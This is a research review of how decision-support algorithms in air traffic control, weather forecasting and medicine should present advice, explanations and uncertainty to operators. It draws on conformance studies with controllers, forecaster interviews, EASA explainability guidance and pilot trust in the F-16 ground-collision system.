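Confidence scores suit work with many similar predictions and quick feedback. A forecast office finds out the next day whether it rained, so it can correct a tool's percentages by comparing them with the results. Verbal hedges take less effort to interpret but are less precise, since one doctor may take "possibly infected" to mean 20% and another 60%. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which the first-person hedge "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal one did.

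Abstaining is the clearest way for an algorithm to signal uncertainty, but it leaves the operator without help. The controllers in the 1992 simulation disliked looking away from the traffic and finding no solution on display. A tool that often abstains should therefore let the operator see that it has no answer without having to search for one.

A warning about unfamiliar inputs can catch errors that a confidence score misses. The skin-lesion tool had a reliability score based on how closely its processing of a new image resembled its processing of training images. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11. Every participant saw the reliability scores, so the experiment can't show whether they improved people's judgement.

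Such a warning also covers only the information the tool receives. Conflict software without weather data treats two aircraft near a storm the same as two aircraft in clear skies, so the storm does not trigger a warning. The agency would have to tell controllers about this limit in training, or use a separate weather feed to flag any proposed turn towards a storm.

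## Whether advice should match the operator's own methods

Besides adding explanations and confidence scores to an algorithm's advice, designers can change the advice itself to resemble what the operator would have done alone. Most research on this idea comes from air traffic control, where a problem often has several good answers.

### Several safe ways to separate two aircraft

At cruising altitude, controllers usually have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted breach of both limits. The controller detects it by projecting the aircraft's paths several minutes ahead, then resolves it by telling one or more crews to change course, altitude or speed.

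When two aircraft at the same altitude are approaching the same point at right angles, the controller can turn the first behind the second, turn the second behind the first, give both a smaller turn, or send one up 1,000 feet. All of these can be safe, but they differ in how much they delay each flight and how much work they create. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reports that studies disagree about which kind of instruction controllers use most, with some finding that it is turns and others changes of altitude.

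Conformance is the match between an algorithm's solution and how the operator would solve the same problem. Advice to turn the first of two aircraft behind the second conforms for a controller who would have done that, but not for a colleague who would have turned the second. Both turns may be equally safe, so conformance doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

Transparency, meaning information about what a system is doing and how it works, can also help controllers accept advice. A transparent tool can propose an unfamiliar turn and show the controller why the turn works, whereas a conformal tool proposes a familiar one. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that transparency and conformance can vary independently. For example, a tool could propose a familiar turn without giving any reasons.

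### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A European project called MUFASA tested conformance by presenting controllers' own earlier solutions to them as a machine's advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the fullest account. Sixteen controllers in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenarios. About three weeks later, they met the same conflicts again, this time with advice they believed was automated. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers disguised the repeated scenarios by rotating the map and renaming points on it, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

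Controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues'. They responded to their own in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. But traffic affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 75% of all advice in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones, perhaps partly because they had less time when busy and checked the advice less carefully.

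The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 exact copies of their own solutions. Copying reduced the rejection rate only from 43% to 25%, and a real tool would match their solutions less closely.

Controllers who rejected their own earlier solutions were not necessarily making a mistake. The researchers had told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to look for a better one. The controllers had also had more practice by then. The experiment measured whether they accepted the advice, not whether the solutions they chose instead were better, so it can't show whether matching the advice to their own methods improved their decisions.

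### Three possible reasons

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine in training, to try to explain these rejections. They tested whether controllers solve the same conflict inconsistently, whether controllers are biased against advice from a machine, and whether a more informative display would help.

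Each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times as a test of consistency. Seven mostly steered one aircraft behind the other, four mostly steered one in front, and three did each twice. That 11 of the 14 favored one option is weak evidence of fixed habits. A person choosing at random would make the same choice at least three times out of four in 63% of cases, so about nine of the 14 would seem consistent by chance.

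In a later analysis that also covered the Irish controllers, Westin found that people were consistent about broad choices, such as passing in front or behind, but not about the direction or exact angle of a turn. This could explain some of the rejections, because a controller who still wants to pass behind the other aircraft may reject a replay if they would now turn left instead of right.

The test of bias was inconclusive. The five experienced controllers were told that some advice came from another controller and some from automation, but they accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so there were almost no rejections to compare. They rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and closer to their own methods, even though the solutions were the same. Some also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

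The trainees tried two versions of a diagram showing which headings and speeds would avoid a conflict. They found the more detailed version much better for understanding the advice, but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions based on their own methods and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. A difference of two decisions is too small to confirm or contradict the earlier result, so inconsistency remains a plausible but unproven cause of the rejections.

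### Personal, group and optimised advice

Replaying a solution works only if the controller has already faced the same conflict. A practical tool would have to predict how the controller would solve a new one. MAHALO, a later European project, tried to build such a tool with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the results for 32 of the roughly 35 controllers who took part in Italy and Sweden.

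Each controller resolved 36 conflicts by hand, then returned several weeks later to supervise a simulated AI that proposed turns. There were three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits.
- Group advice followed the habits of the controllers as a group.
- Optimised advice ignored those habits and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

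The AI presented each kind of advice on three displays. The simplest showed the proposed heading as a line. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also added a text explanation, which included how far apart the aircraft would pass. Controllers saw all nine combinations for two conflicts.

The kind of advice affected controllers' responses, but which kind they preferred varied:

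| Country and conflict | Passing distance the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Advice controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | 6.6 | Optimised |
| Italy, second conflict | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | 10.7 | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, second conflict | 10.5 | Personal and group |

Acceptance also varied. In the first Italian conflict, controllers generally accepted optimised advice as given but made small changes to the other two kinds. On average, they changed the passing distance by 0.54 nautical miles for optimised advice and 1.62 for personal advice. The pattern reversed in the first Swedish conflict, where the average changes were 2.02 nautical miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice. Workload differed significantly in only one of the four cases, the second Italian conflict, where it tended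 to rise as the advice became less personal.

The results were mixed partly because the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. There were too few examples for machine-learning models to learn individual habits reliably, so the researchers built the personal models by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers' solutions varied too much to show clear patterns. In the first Italian conflict, controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own methods than the personal advice was.

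This partly restores the case for conformance, because controllers may have preferred whatever looked most like their own work, whichever model produced it. But they may also have called advice similar because they liked it. The distance they usually left between aircraft is better evidence, because the researchers measured it beforehand. The optimised advice aimed for a particular distance, and controllers who usually left a similar one tended to respond to the advice more favourably. In the second Italian conflict, with the most detailed display, these controllers' median change to the distance was zero, compared with 2.57 nautical miles for the others.

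That analysis should still be interpreted cautiously. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences out of 84 possible comparisons (two conflicts in each of two countries, three displays and seven measures), and chance alone would produce about four. One of the 11 was in the opposite direction, and the groups compared had only seven or nine people.

The displays had no significant overall effect on any measure. More information tended, if anything, to make responses less favourable, perhaps because it showed controllers that the AI's target distance differed from the one they preferred. In the second Italian conflict, however, adding information raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for the other two kinds. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary of the project, argues that transparency should make people accept good advice more and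 poor advice less. A designer who judged displays by average acceptance could therefore discard one that helped controllers spot bad advice.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that highly personal advice with little transparency brought the greatest benefits, and that transparency is not required "as long as the system is doing the right thing". The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Italian results. The second offers little guidance for live work, where controllers need information because they can't assume the system is right.

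### A plain solution, a heat map and a storyboard

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared displays more directly. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes tests with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm generated many possible solutions to a conflict and chose the best based on the duration of any conflict, the length of the routes and the number of instructions.

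The plain display showed the chosen routes, the instructions for each aircraft and the smallest distance between aircraft. A heat map added green areas where aircraft could safely go and red areas where they would conflict. A storyboard showed the solution as a series of steps, along with a less efficient alternative and the latest point at which the controller could act.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew their own solution. They answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5, with these average scores:

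| What participants rated | Plain solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding the solution (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Ease of understanding the solution (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Wish to use the tool again | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| Confidence while using it | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

All 11 experts said they preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six students also chose it, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. People were no more confident with the plain display than with the others, so its appeal probably came from convenience rather than trust. Even its score for future use was only just above neutral.

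Participants complained that the heat map covered important information on the radar screen and that the storyboard took too long to read. They considered both less useful in complex traffic, where an explanation might seem most valuable. Hurter and colleagues describe these displays as "less operationally acceptable", meaning that they did not suit live work.

Controllers may still want supporting information, even though the experts preferred the plain display. That display already showed the routes and the smallest distance between aircraft, which is much of what a controller needs to check a solution. The heat map and storyboard mostly explained why the algorithm selected that solution over others. The experts also had little training with either, so unfamiliarity may explain some of their dislike.

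When participants discussed the advice, experts compared the algorithm's solution with their own and tended to assume that theirs was best. Some said they often moved several aircraft a little to avoid delaying one a lot, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that participants rejected some valid solutions simply because they did not match their own strategy. Students more often doubted their own solution when the algorithm disagreed. Advice that matches the operator's own method might therefore reduce unjustified rejection by experts, but it would remove a chance for students, who defer more readily, to learn another method.

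Most participants also saw little use for advice on conflicts between two aircraft, but more use for it when three or more were involved. MUFASA and MAHALO both tested two-aircraft conflicts. Controllers might care less about conformance in harder conflicts, where they don't have a solution ready.

### When controllers want explanations

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its form. Valle, Lema and colleagues tested this with Spanish operational staff in the TAPAS project and reported the work in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. One tool helped planners prevent overcrowded airspace the day before a flight, and another helped controllers resolve conflicts as they arose.

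The planning tool could show every step it took to assign delays to flights. Planners found this too detailed for daily work but thought it would be useful in training and certification. They already relied on a European system because it solved the problem, even though it assigns delays without explaining them. They were more interested in the effects of a proposed solution, such as how much delay it would save and how many flights it would affect.

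The conflict tool listed predicted conflicts and ranked possible instructions. Controllers wanted to see a single solution by default, with the option to look for others. Besides the solution, they mainly wanted to know which aircraft were involved, how much time remained, how close the aircraft would get and when the flight should return to its planned route. They said they rarely had time for more. Controllers have also said in interviews that explanations are less necessary when advice agrees with their own assessment.

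Valle and colleagues found that people wanted explanations during training but stopped examining them closely once they understood the tool's approach. Paying less attention to explanations is reasonable when the tool behaves consistently, but controllers might need them again if a software update changed the approach or the traffic was unfamiliar.

The controllers also tended to accept workable solutions that differed from their own. This weakens the case for conformance, although the study used questionnaires, discussions and observation, and did not compare conformal advice with other advice. The finding is compatible with the MUFASA result, where controllers accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions. Controllers seem to prefer familiar advice but will often accept other advice.

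### What copying the operator costs

Controllers would readily accept a tool that always proposed what they were about to do, but it would not change their decisions. It might save a few seconds, or help a tired controller who would otherwise have found no solution. Apart from these cases, advice is valuable only when it is better than what the operator would have done.

If the most efficient solution saves 60 seconds of flying time compared with the controller's own, and controllers accept it 57% of the time, the average saving is 34 seconds per conflict. A copy of the controller's own solution saves nothing, even if they always accept it. A compromise that controllers accept 75% of the time beats the 34-second average only if it saves more than about 46 seconds each time they accept it.

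A tool that copies an operator's methods can also repeat the operator's errors, as Westin and colleagues acknowledge. If a controller habitually turns heavy aircraft too late, a tool trained on that controller's record would propose the same late turn, and the controller could take this as confirmation. The agreement would be weak evidence that the turn is correct, because the tool's judgement is not independent of the controller's. Westin warns that personalised systems can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform, which makes poor trust calibration likely.

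Conformal advice can interfere with the method it is meant to copy. The MAHALO advice always moved one aircraft, which did not suit controllers who preferred to turn both slightly. According to CORDIS, any advice also gives controllers the extra task of comparing it with their own plan. A highly personalised tool might also cause difficulties at the end of a shift, when a colleague has to take over traffic arranged in someone else's style.

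Advice that balances a controller's own methods against the fastest route may keep much of the benefit of matching those methods. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes a 2024 study by Guleria and colleagues that compared conformal advice, the fastest route and a balance between them. Controllers liked the conformal advice most, with the balanced advice a close second. Personalisation takes a lot of data, however. In related work, the same group recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, and the models predicted only turns. One controller rejected a colleague's solution unless it looked identical to their own, while the other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's methods.

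Designers could let controllers set the distance they like to leave between aircraft, within safe limits, instead of modelling each controller's whole way of working. The algorithm would then look for the most efficient solution at that distance. This would personalise the feature that seemed to matter most in MAHALO. It would also give controllers some influence over the output, which made people more willing to use an imperfect model in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

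Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice that closely matches controllers' own methods and gradually making it more efficient as trust grows. But controllers would have learned to trust the tool while it agreed with them, which gives them little basis for judging whether to trust it when it disagrees. They would need to know when the advice was changing and to see how well the new solutions worked.

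Designers also need a standard of quality that doesn't depend on what a particular controller would have done. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to AI agents. With such a standard, researchers could check whether an unfamiliar solution was safe and efficient before treating a controller's rejection of it as a problem to fix.

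## How to find out what information operators need

Designers can start from the decisions operators make and work back to the facts each decision depends on, which are its information requirements. Often, they start with what an algorithm can easily display and ask operators about it only at the end. In the ARTIMATION project, for example, controllers saw charts of the factors that had contributed most to a predicted take-off delay, and complained that the charts did not convey why those factors mattered operationally.

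### Studying how experts decide

Asking operators what they need to know often gives a poor answer, because skilled people do much of their work without conscious thought. One controller said that explaining the job to a beginner was like explaining how to walk.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for uncovering this kind of knowledge. One of them is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s. An interviewer asks an operator about a single difficult incident instead of the job in general. The operator first tells the story, and then the two draw up a timeline and mark each point where the operator could have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the operator noticed, what they expected to happen and which options they rejected. Finally, the interviewer asks what would have changed the decision and what a novice would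 have missed. If a controller answers that a stronger wind would have made them turn the other aircraft, wind belongs on the list of information requirements.

Another technique is to have people think aloud while they work. *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) combined the two techniques in interviews with forecasters at the US National Weather Service. Each forecaster described a recent storm that was hard to forecast, then thought aloud while reading about a new AI tool.

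Both techniques have weaknesses. People remember dramatic incidents better than routine ones and may invent reasons for a choice afterwards, while thinking aloud can interfere with fast work. So analysts also watch operators at work and compare several people's accounts.

### From goals to information

Goal-directed task analysis, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, turns interviews into a structured list. It builds on her account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The analysis has five steps:

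1. Ask experienced operators about their main goals, leaving aside the equipment they use now. A controller's main goal is to keep aircraft safely apart.
2. Break each goal into smaller ones, such as resolving a predicted conflict.
3. List the decisions each smaller goal requires, as questions. One is whether turning the first aircraft would keep it clear of all the others.
4. For each decision, list what the operator has to perceive, understand and project.
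5. Ask other operators to correct the result.

To answer the question in step 3, the controller has to perceive each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed. They then have to understand how these combine, for instance whether the two aircraft are converging and how quickly. They also have to project how close the aircraft would come after the turn, and whether a third aircraft would be in the way. The 1992 conflict software displayed only "R30", so controllers had to work out the consequences themselves.

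Lists like these can grow very long, but a designer can shorten them by asking, for each fact, whether any plausible value would change the decision. For example, if a controller would accept a turn regardless of the algorithm's internal score for it, the display can omit the score.

The method has two gaps. It is organised by goals rather than time, so it doesn't show when the operator needs each fact. It also describes the job rather than the tool, so an analyst who asks only about separating aircraft may never learn that controllers need to know the software has no weather data. The analyst will find that requirement only by treating "Should I rely on this advice?" as a separate decision.

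### What the tool is doing, why, and what it expects

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model helps with the second gap. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014 for software agents that plan or act alongside people. It applies Endsley's three levels to the agent:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing or proposing, and its goal. For example, it proposes turning the first aircraft 20 degrees right to pass behind the second.
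- Level 2 covers why. A descent would have been shorter, but another aircraft is in the way.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, and how uncertain it is. The aircraft should pass 7 nautical miles apart, or 6 if the wind changes.

In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, 30 people managed simulated unmanned vehicles and chose between two plans, one of which an agent recommended. When they saw more of the levels of information, they were better at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, without taking longer. The MAHALO displays for controllers added detail similarly but had no significant overall effect.

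The model is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a set of instructions. Controllers can see much of the traffic for themselves, so the reasons for a turn may add little to what they know, whereas its predicted result lets them check the turn. The three levels also concern the agent's current plan, so a designer who follows them closely could still leave out how often the tool has been wrong and what data it lacks.

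### A worked example

The table below applies these methods to a proposed turn for one of two converging aircraft. It also lists when each piece of information stops being useful. The entries are illustrative, and a designer would need to check them with controllers.

| Decision | Question | Information | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the tool in this sector today | Does it work in these conditions? | Its record on similar traffic; the fact that it has no weather data | Before the shift |
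| Whether to look at the advice | Is there a solution, and is there time to read it? | Which aircraft are in conflict; time remaining; whether the tool found a turn | When the alert appears |
| Whether the turn is safe | Will it separate the two aircraft without creating a new conflict? | Closest distance after the turn; other aircraft, storms and restricted airspace near the new path | While there is still time to find another solution |
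| Whether to prefer it to the controller's own plan | What does it gain? | Extra distance flown; number of instructions; effect on the next sector | Before the controller speaks to a crew |
| Whether to issue it now | Can the crew still fly it? | The last moment at which the turn would work | Before the controller speaks to the crew |
| Whether to step in again | Is the turn working? | The aircraft's actual heading; updated closest distance | While another instruction could still keep the aircraft apart |
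| When to send the aircraft back to its route | Is it clear of the other aircraft? | The earliest safe point for turning back | Before the aircraft reaches that point |
| Whether to report a fault or change how the tool is used | Was the advice sound? | The data the tool received; its proposal; what the controller saw and did | Before the next similar case, and before anyone deletes the records |

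The last column sets limits on the display. Suppose the turn works only if the aircraft starts it within 120 seconds. If the controller and crew take the full 49 seconds that the 1992 researchers allowed for, the proposal has to appear within 71 seconds. If the controller may reject it and would then need 20 seconds to find another turn, the limit falls to 51 seconds. An explanation that takes another 30 seconds to read would have to appear within 21 seconds.

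Some facts also belong in more than one row. The lack of weather data is relevant before the shift, but it matters most when a storm crosses the proposed path, and a busy controller may not remember it then.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. The information should come at the right time and in the right amount of detail. This definition covers both a general account of how a tool works and the reasons for a specific recommendation.

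EASA separates the needs of operators from those of developers. Operational explainability is for people who use the system, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to understand the design in more depth. For example, an engineer looking for bias in a model may need to know which inputs affect its output across thousands of cases, while a controller may need only the closest distance between two aircraft.

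EASA asks designers to work out what need operators have for explanation of each system output. An explanation is relevant if it helps the operator judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the data it used, the factors it took into account or a trade-off between, say, cost and risk. This is a good test because it depends on whether operators can use the explanation, not on whether they like it. EASA also recognises that some explanations should not raise trust, such as a warning that the system has malfunctioned.

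The advice on detail is less convincing. EASA suggests that the amount of detail should depend on the operator's expertise, available time and general trust in the system. The less operators trust the system, the more detail they may want before they accept a decision. But a designer who followed this advice could give the least information to operators who trust the system too much. Expertise and time pressure are better reasons to shorten an explanation.

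Much of this framework is not yet binding. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists Issue 02 of its AI guidance as published in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 as published in June 2026. The new draft extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and additional AI techniques, and EASA invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Once these rules are final, designers will still have to find out what a particular group of operators needs.

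### What operators ask before using a tool

In 2019, Carrie Cai and colleagues reported interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the AI was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what its "point of view" was, for example whether it tended to be strict or lenient in borderline cases. They compared this with what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions.

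Knowing what a tool is optimised for can change how an operator should read its output. As with the infection alarm, a stricter threshold makes a flag more convincing but makes the absence of a flag less reassuring. A pathologist who doesn't know how strict the tool is can't tell how much to rely on a flag or its absence.

Cains and colleagues showed each of 16 weather forecasters one of two experimental tools, which predicted either large hail or the type of storm. The forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read six more pieces of information about it, and said whether each one made it more or less trustworthy. They then rated the tool again.

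| Information | Forecasters who saw it | Raised trustworthiness | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well past predictions matched events | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| The AI technique | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How the developers trained it | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| A website for exploring the output | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The input variables | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
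| A comparison with an official hail forecast | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Its use with a weather model it was not trained on | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

(The published counts for training cover only 14 of the 16 forecasters.)

The reasons for these judgements are more useful to a designer than the totals. Forecasters wanted to know whether the training data covered enough seasons and the region they worked in. One thought the storm data covered too short a period. Some were reassured that people had labelled the training images by hand, but others pointed out that experts often disagree about how to classify a storm. Forecasters liked seeing familiar variables among the inputs, but two wanted to know how strongly the output depended on each one. Exploring the output helped because they could watch the predicted storms develop hour by hour and compare them with their own understanding of the weather.

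A record of past accuracy helps only people who can interpret it. Two forecasters said they didn't have enough information to understand the statistics. Another interpreted the hail tool's results correctly but doubted that interpretation because forecasting tools don't usually do well on rare events.

Nearly everything in the table raised forecasters' assessments of trustworthiness, perhaps partly because most of the information was favourable. The experiment can't show whether they would have lowered their assessment of a poor tool by the right amount. The last row is the most informative on this point. Developers had trained the storm tool on one weather model and then applied it to another, which is a reason for caution, yet more forecasters raised their assessment than lowered it. Some knew the second model well and thought the predicted storms were in sensible places.

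Forecasters needed more than information to adopt the tool. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and one forecaster who gave an 8 still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Others asked for practice on several past cases, general training in AI, and an explanation of what the tool added to the many they already had.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) added 13 interviews about coastal fog to these 16. Several of the 29 forecasters worried that AI would miss rare or extreme weather because it had been trained on too few examples. One feared that people would come to trust a tool and use it in conditions its training data did not cover. The AI label mattered less, and none of the 12 forecasters who learned only at the end that the product was AI said this lowered their opinion of it.

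The interviews also revealed needs that forecasters did not know they had. Several believed that AI tools keep learning from their mistakes, and so might expect errors to correct themselves, but developers usually train a model once and update it only occasionally. Wirz and colleagues also heard AI described as free of human bias, even though people had labelled the storm tool's training images. Forecasters would not ask for corrections to beliefs they thought were true, so designers need to find out what operators already believe as well as what they want to know.

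### What they need during a decision

Forecasters' needs changed when they imagined using a tool in live work. Before the interviews, Cains and colleagues had them rate 20 kinds of information twice, once for learning about new guidance and once for using it operationally. At least half considered seven kinds essential for both, including the tool's inputs, its accuracy and typical failures, and a way to compare its predictions with observations.

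These differences can help designers decide what belongs in training and what belongs on the screen. At least half of the forecasters considered details of how the tool produced its output, what data it learned from and how it had handled past cases essential only for learning about it. In live work, most wanted to compare its latest forecast with similar guidance for the same time and see how the forecast had changed between updates.

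A fact learned in training can still save time later. One forecaster said that knowing which factors a tool had already combined would mean not having to check them all separately. But an operator who skips these checks could miss a bad input, so the display should still make the inputs easy to inspect.

In 2025, researchers in Singapore studied controllers' needs by asking first why they would want an explanation at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, three of them instructors, in sessions lasting from two to three and a half hours. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They considered 11 possible goals for an explanation, which the researchers had adapted from a general framework for explainable AI. These were the responses for eight of the goals:

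| Goal of the explanation | Response of the eight controllers |
|---|---|
| To write a report | All eight wanted one |
| To inform a supervisor | Seven wanted one |
| To learn from the AI | Six wanted one; the other two mainly wanted it after live work |
| To understand why similar conflicts got different advice | Six wanted one; the other two mainly wanted it after live work |
| To resolve a disagreement with the AI | Half wanted one |
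| To weigh the advice against traffic in other sectors | Half wanted one |
| To decide whether to trust an unfamiliar tool | One wanted one, two wanted it on request, five did not |
| To confirm advice they already agreed with | Seven did not want one; one wanted it on request |

The controllers also said they strongly needed explanations when they suspected that the advice was unsafe or biased, for example when the AI repeatedly gave priority to higher aircraft. Half wanted an explanation when pursuing the remaining goal, which was to improve the advice by adjusting it.

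Controllers differed on whether they needed an explanation when they disagreed with the AI. One said that after rejecting the advice there was usually no need to know the reasons for it. Others thought the advice might be based on something they had missed. Both views can be right, since an explanation is worth reading only if there is time and it could change the decision. The controllers suggested a "Why?" button and a preview of what would happen if they accepted the advice. They wanted short phrases on the screen, such as one naming the two aircraft and the headings that would separate them.

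The responses about unfamiliar tools suggest a problem with using explanations to build trust. One controller pointed out that people who distrust an AI will also distrust its explanations. Independent evidence, such as a record of how the AI's past advice turned out, avoids some of this problem.

### What they need afterwards

The controllers wanted explanations most often for reports and supervisors, but ranked these two goals as the least important of the 11, with median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5. They ranked ensuring safety first, with a median of 1.5. The differences were not statistically significant overall, but they suggest that the design of a live display should not be based on how often controllers want explanations. A controller may want only a single distance on the screen during work, but a full explanation for a report the following week.

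Operators have time for detail after the event, and the controllers asked for explanations alongside replays of the radar picture. They also hoped AI could save them time by transcribing conversations and drafting reports. Two liked the idea that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me". Such a report would not suit an investigator, who needs to know what happened even if it reflects badly on the controller.

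It is safer to base a report on a record made at the time. EASA says designers should provide a way to record enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs and how the operator interacted with it. With these records, an airline or air traffic agency can check whether staff use the tool safely, the developer can look for drift in the data the tool receives, and accident investigators can establish the order of events. When a controller rejects a turn the tool advised, the record should include both the advice and the controller's own instruction, so that someone can later simulate both.

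Operators can also use records of past events to learn when to rely on a tool. One forecaster told Cains and colleagues that their office sometimes looks back at an event with a new tool to see whether it would have helped. This gives staff feedback on the tool's accuracy without putting the public at risk. It works best if staff choose the events before looking at the tool's output. Otherwise, they may remember only its most striking successes or failures.

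### When stated wishes mislead

These studies are better at revealing possible needs than at measuring how common they are. If 20% of controllers have a particular need, there is a 17% chance that nobody in a random group of eight has it, and about a 3% chance in a group of 16. Unanimity in a small group is also limited evidence of wider agreement. If 70% of controllers wanted explanations for reports, all eight people in a random group would want them about 6% of the time.

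The groups may not have been typical either. Wirz and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who opposed AI may have declined to take part or kept their opposition to themselves. Their last interview was in July 2023, and AI forecasting has changed a lot since. The 29 forecasters include the 16 from the storm study, so the two papers agree partly because they include some of the same people.

A larger problem is that people had to predict their own needs. The controllers had only a description of an AI, so they couldn't experience it cluttering the screen or interrupting a conversation with a pilot. The forecasters studied prototypes, but outside live work. Cains and colleagues recommend comparing what forecasters say with what they do in training and operations, because the two may differ.

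Even when operators accurately report what they want, it may not be what would help them. Most of the controllers saw no need for an explanation when they agreed with the AI. Skipping it saves time if both are right, but if both have overlooked the same storm, nothing prompts the controller to check. A storm warning from a separate system would address this danger without requiring the controller to read an explanation for a turn they already agree with.

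Designers can test whether operators need a piece of information by showing it to only one of two groups and comparing their decisions. Suppose two groups of controllers each judge 40 turns proposed by an algorithm, 10 of which lead into storms, and only one group sees the storms on the display. The group that can't see the storms rejects 4 of the 10 bad turns and 3 of the 30 good ones. If the other group rejects 9 bad turns and 3 good ones, the information has helped controllers tell bad advice from good. If it instead rejects 9 bad turns and 27 good ones, the information has only made controllers reject more advice. A questionnaire might miss this difference, because controllers could value the storm display equally in both cases.

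## Whether trust comes before adoption

If operators have to trust an AI tool before they adopt it, trust should appear before routine use, and few operators should routinely use a tool they distrust. Evidence from fighter pilots and hospital staff gives this claim some support, but evidence from software developers and hurricane forecasters mostly contradicts it.

### Fighter pilots and the ground-collision system

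An F-16 pilot can fly into the ground after losing consciousness in a hard turn, or while concentrating on a target. In late 2014, the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes control, climbs to a safe altitude and gives control back.

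The system acts by itself, so pilots rely on it by leaving it switched on. An unwanted activation could spoil an attack or pull the aircraft out of formation, so pilots would have good reason to switch off a system that often activated needlessly. Engineers therefore made it wait until it was almost too late to prevent a crash, and gave it a recovery manoeuvre similar to the one pilots prefer. Test pilots' trust depended on both features and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) credit the system's success partly to how closely its engineers and test pilots agreed on what it should do.

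*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally trusted the system but were somewhat sceptical. They tended to blame its faults on hardware, which may have protected their trust in the software. Reports of saved lives increased their trust.

One such report concerned a trainee who passed out during a routine flight in May 2016. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the Air Force later released the cockpit video, and by then the system had been credited with saving four lives. An unconscious pilot can't have saved the aircraft, so this was unusually clear evidence that the system worked. Defence Blog cites a later count by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, of ten pilots and nine aircraft saved. The Air Force has since extended the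 system to the F-35A, although Asia Times reported that it had not yet made a save on that aircraft. Air Force Reserve Command says testers also work on fixes for problems that appear in service.

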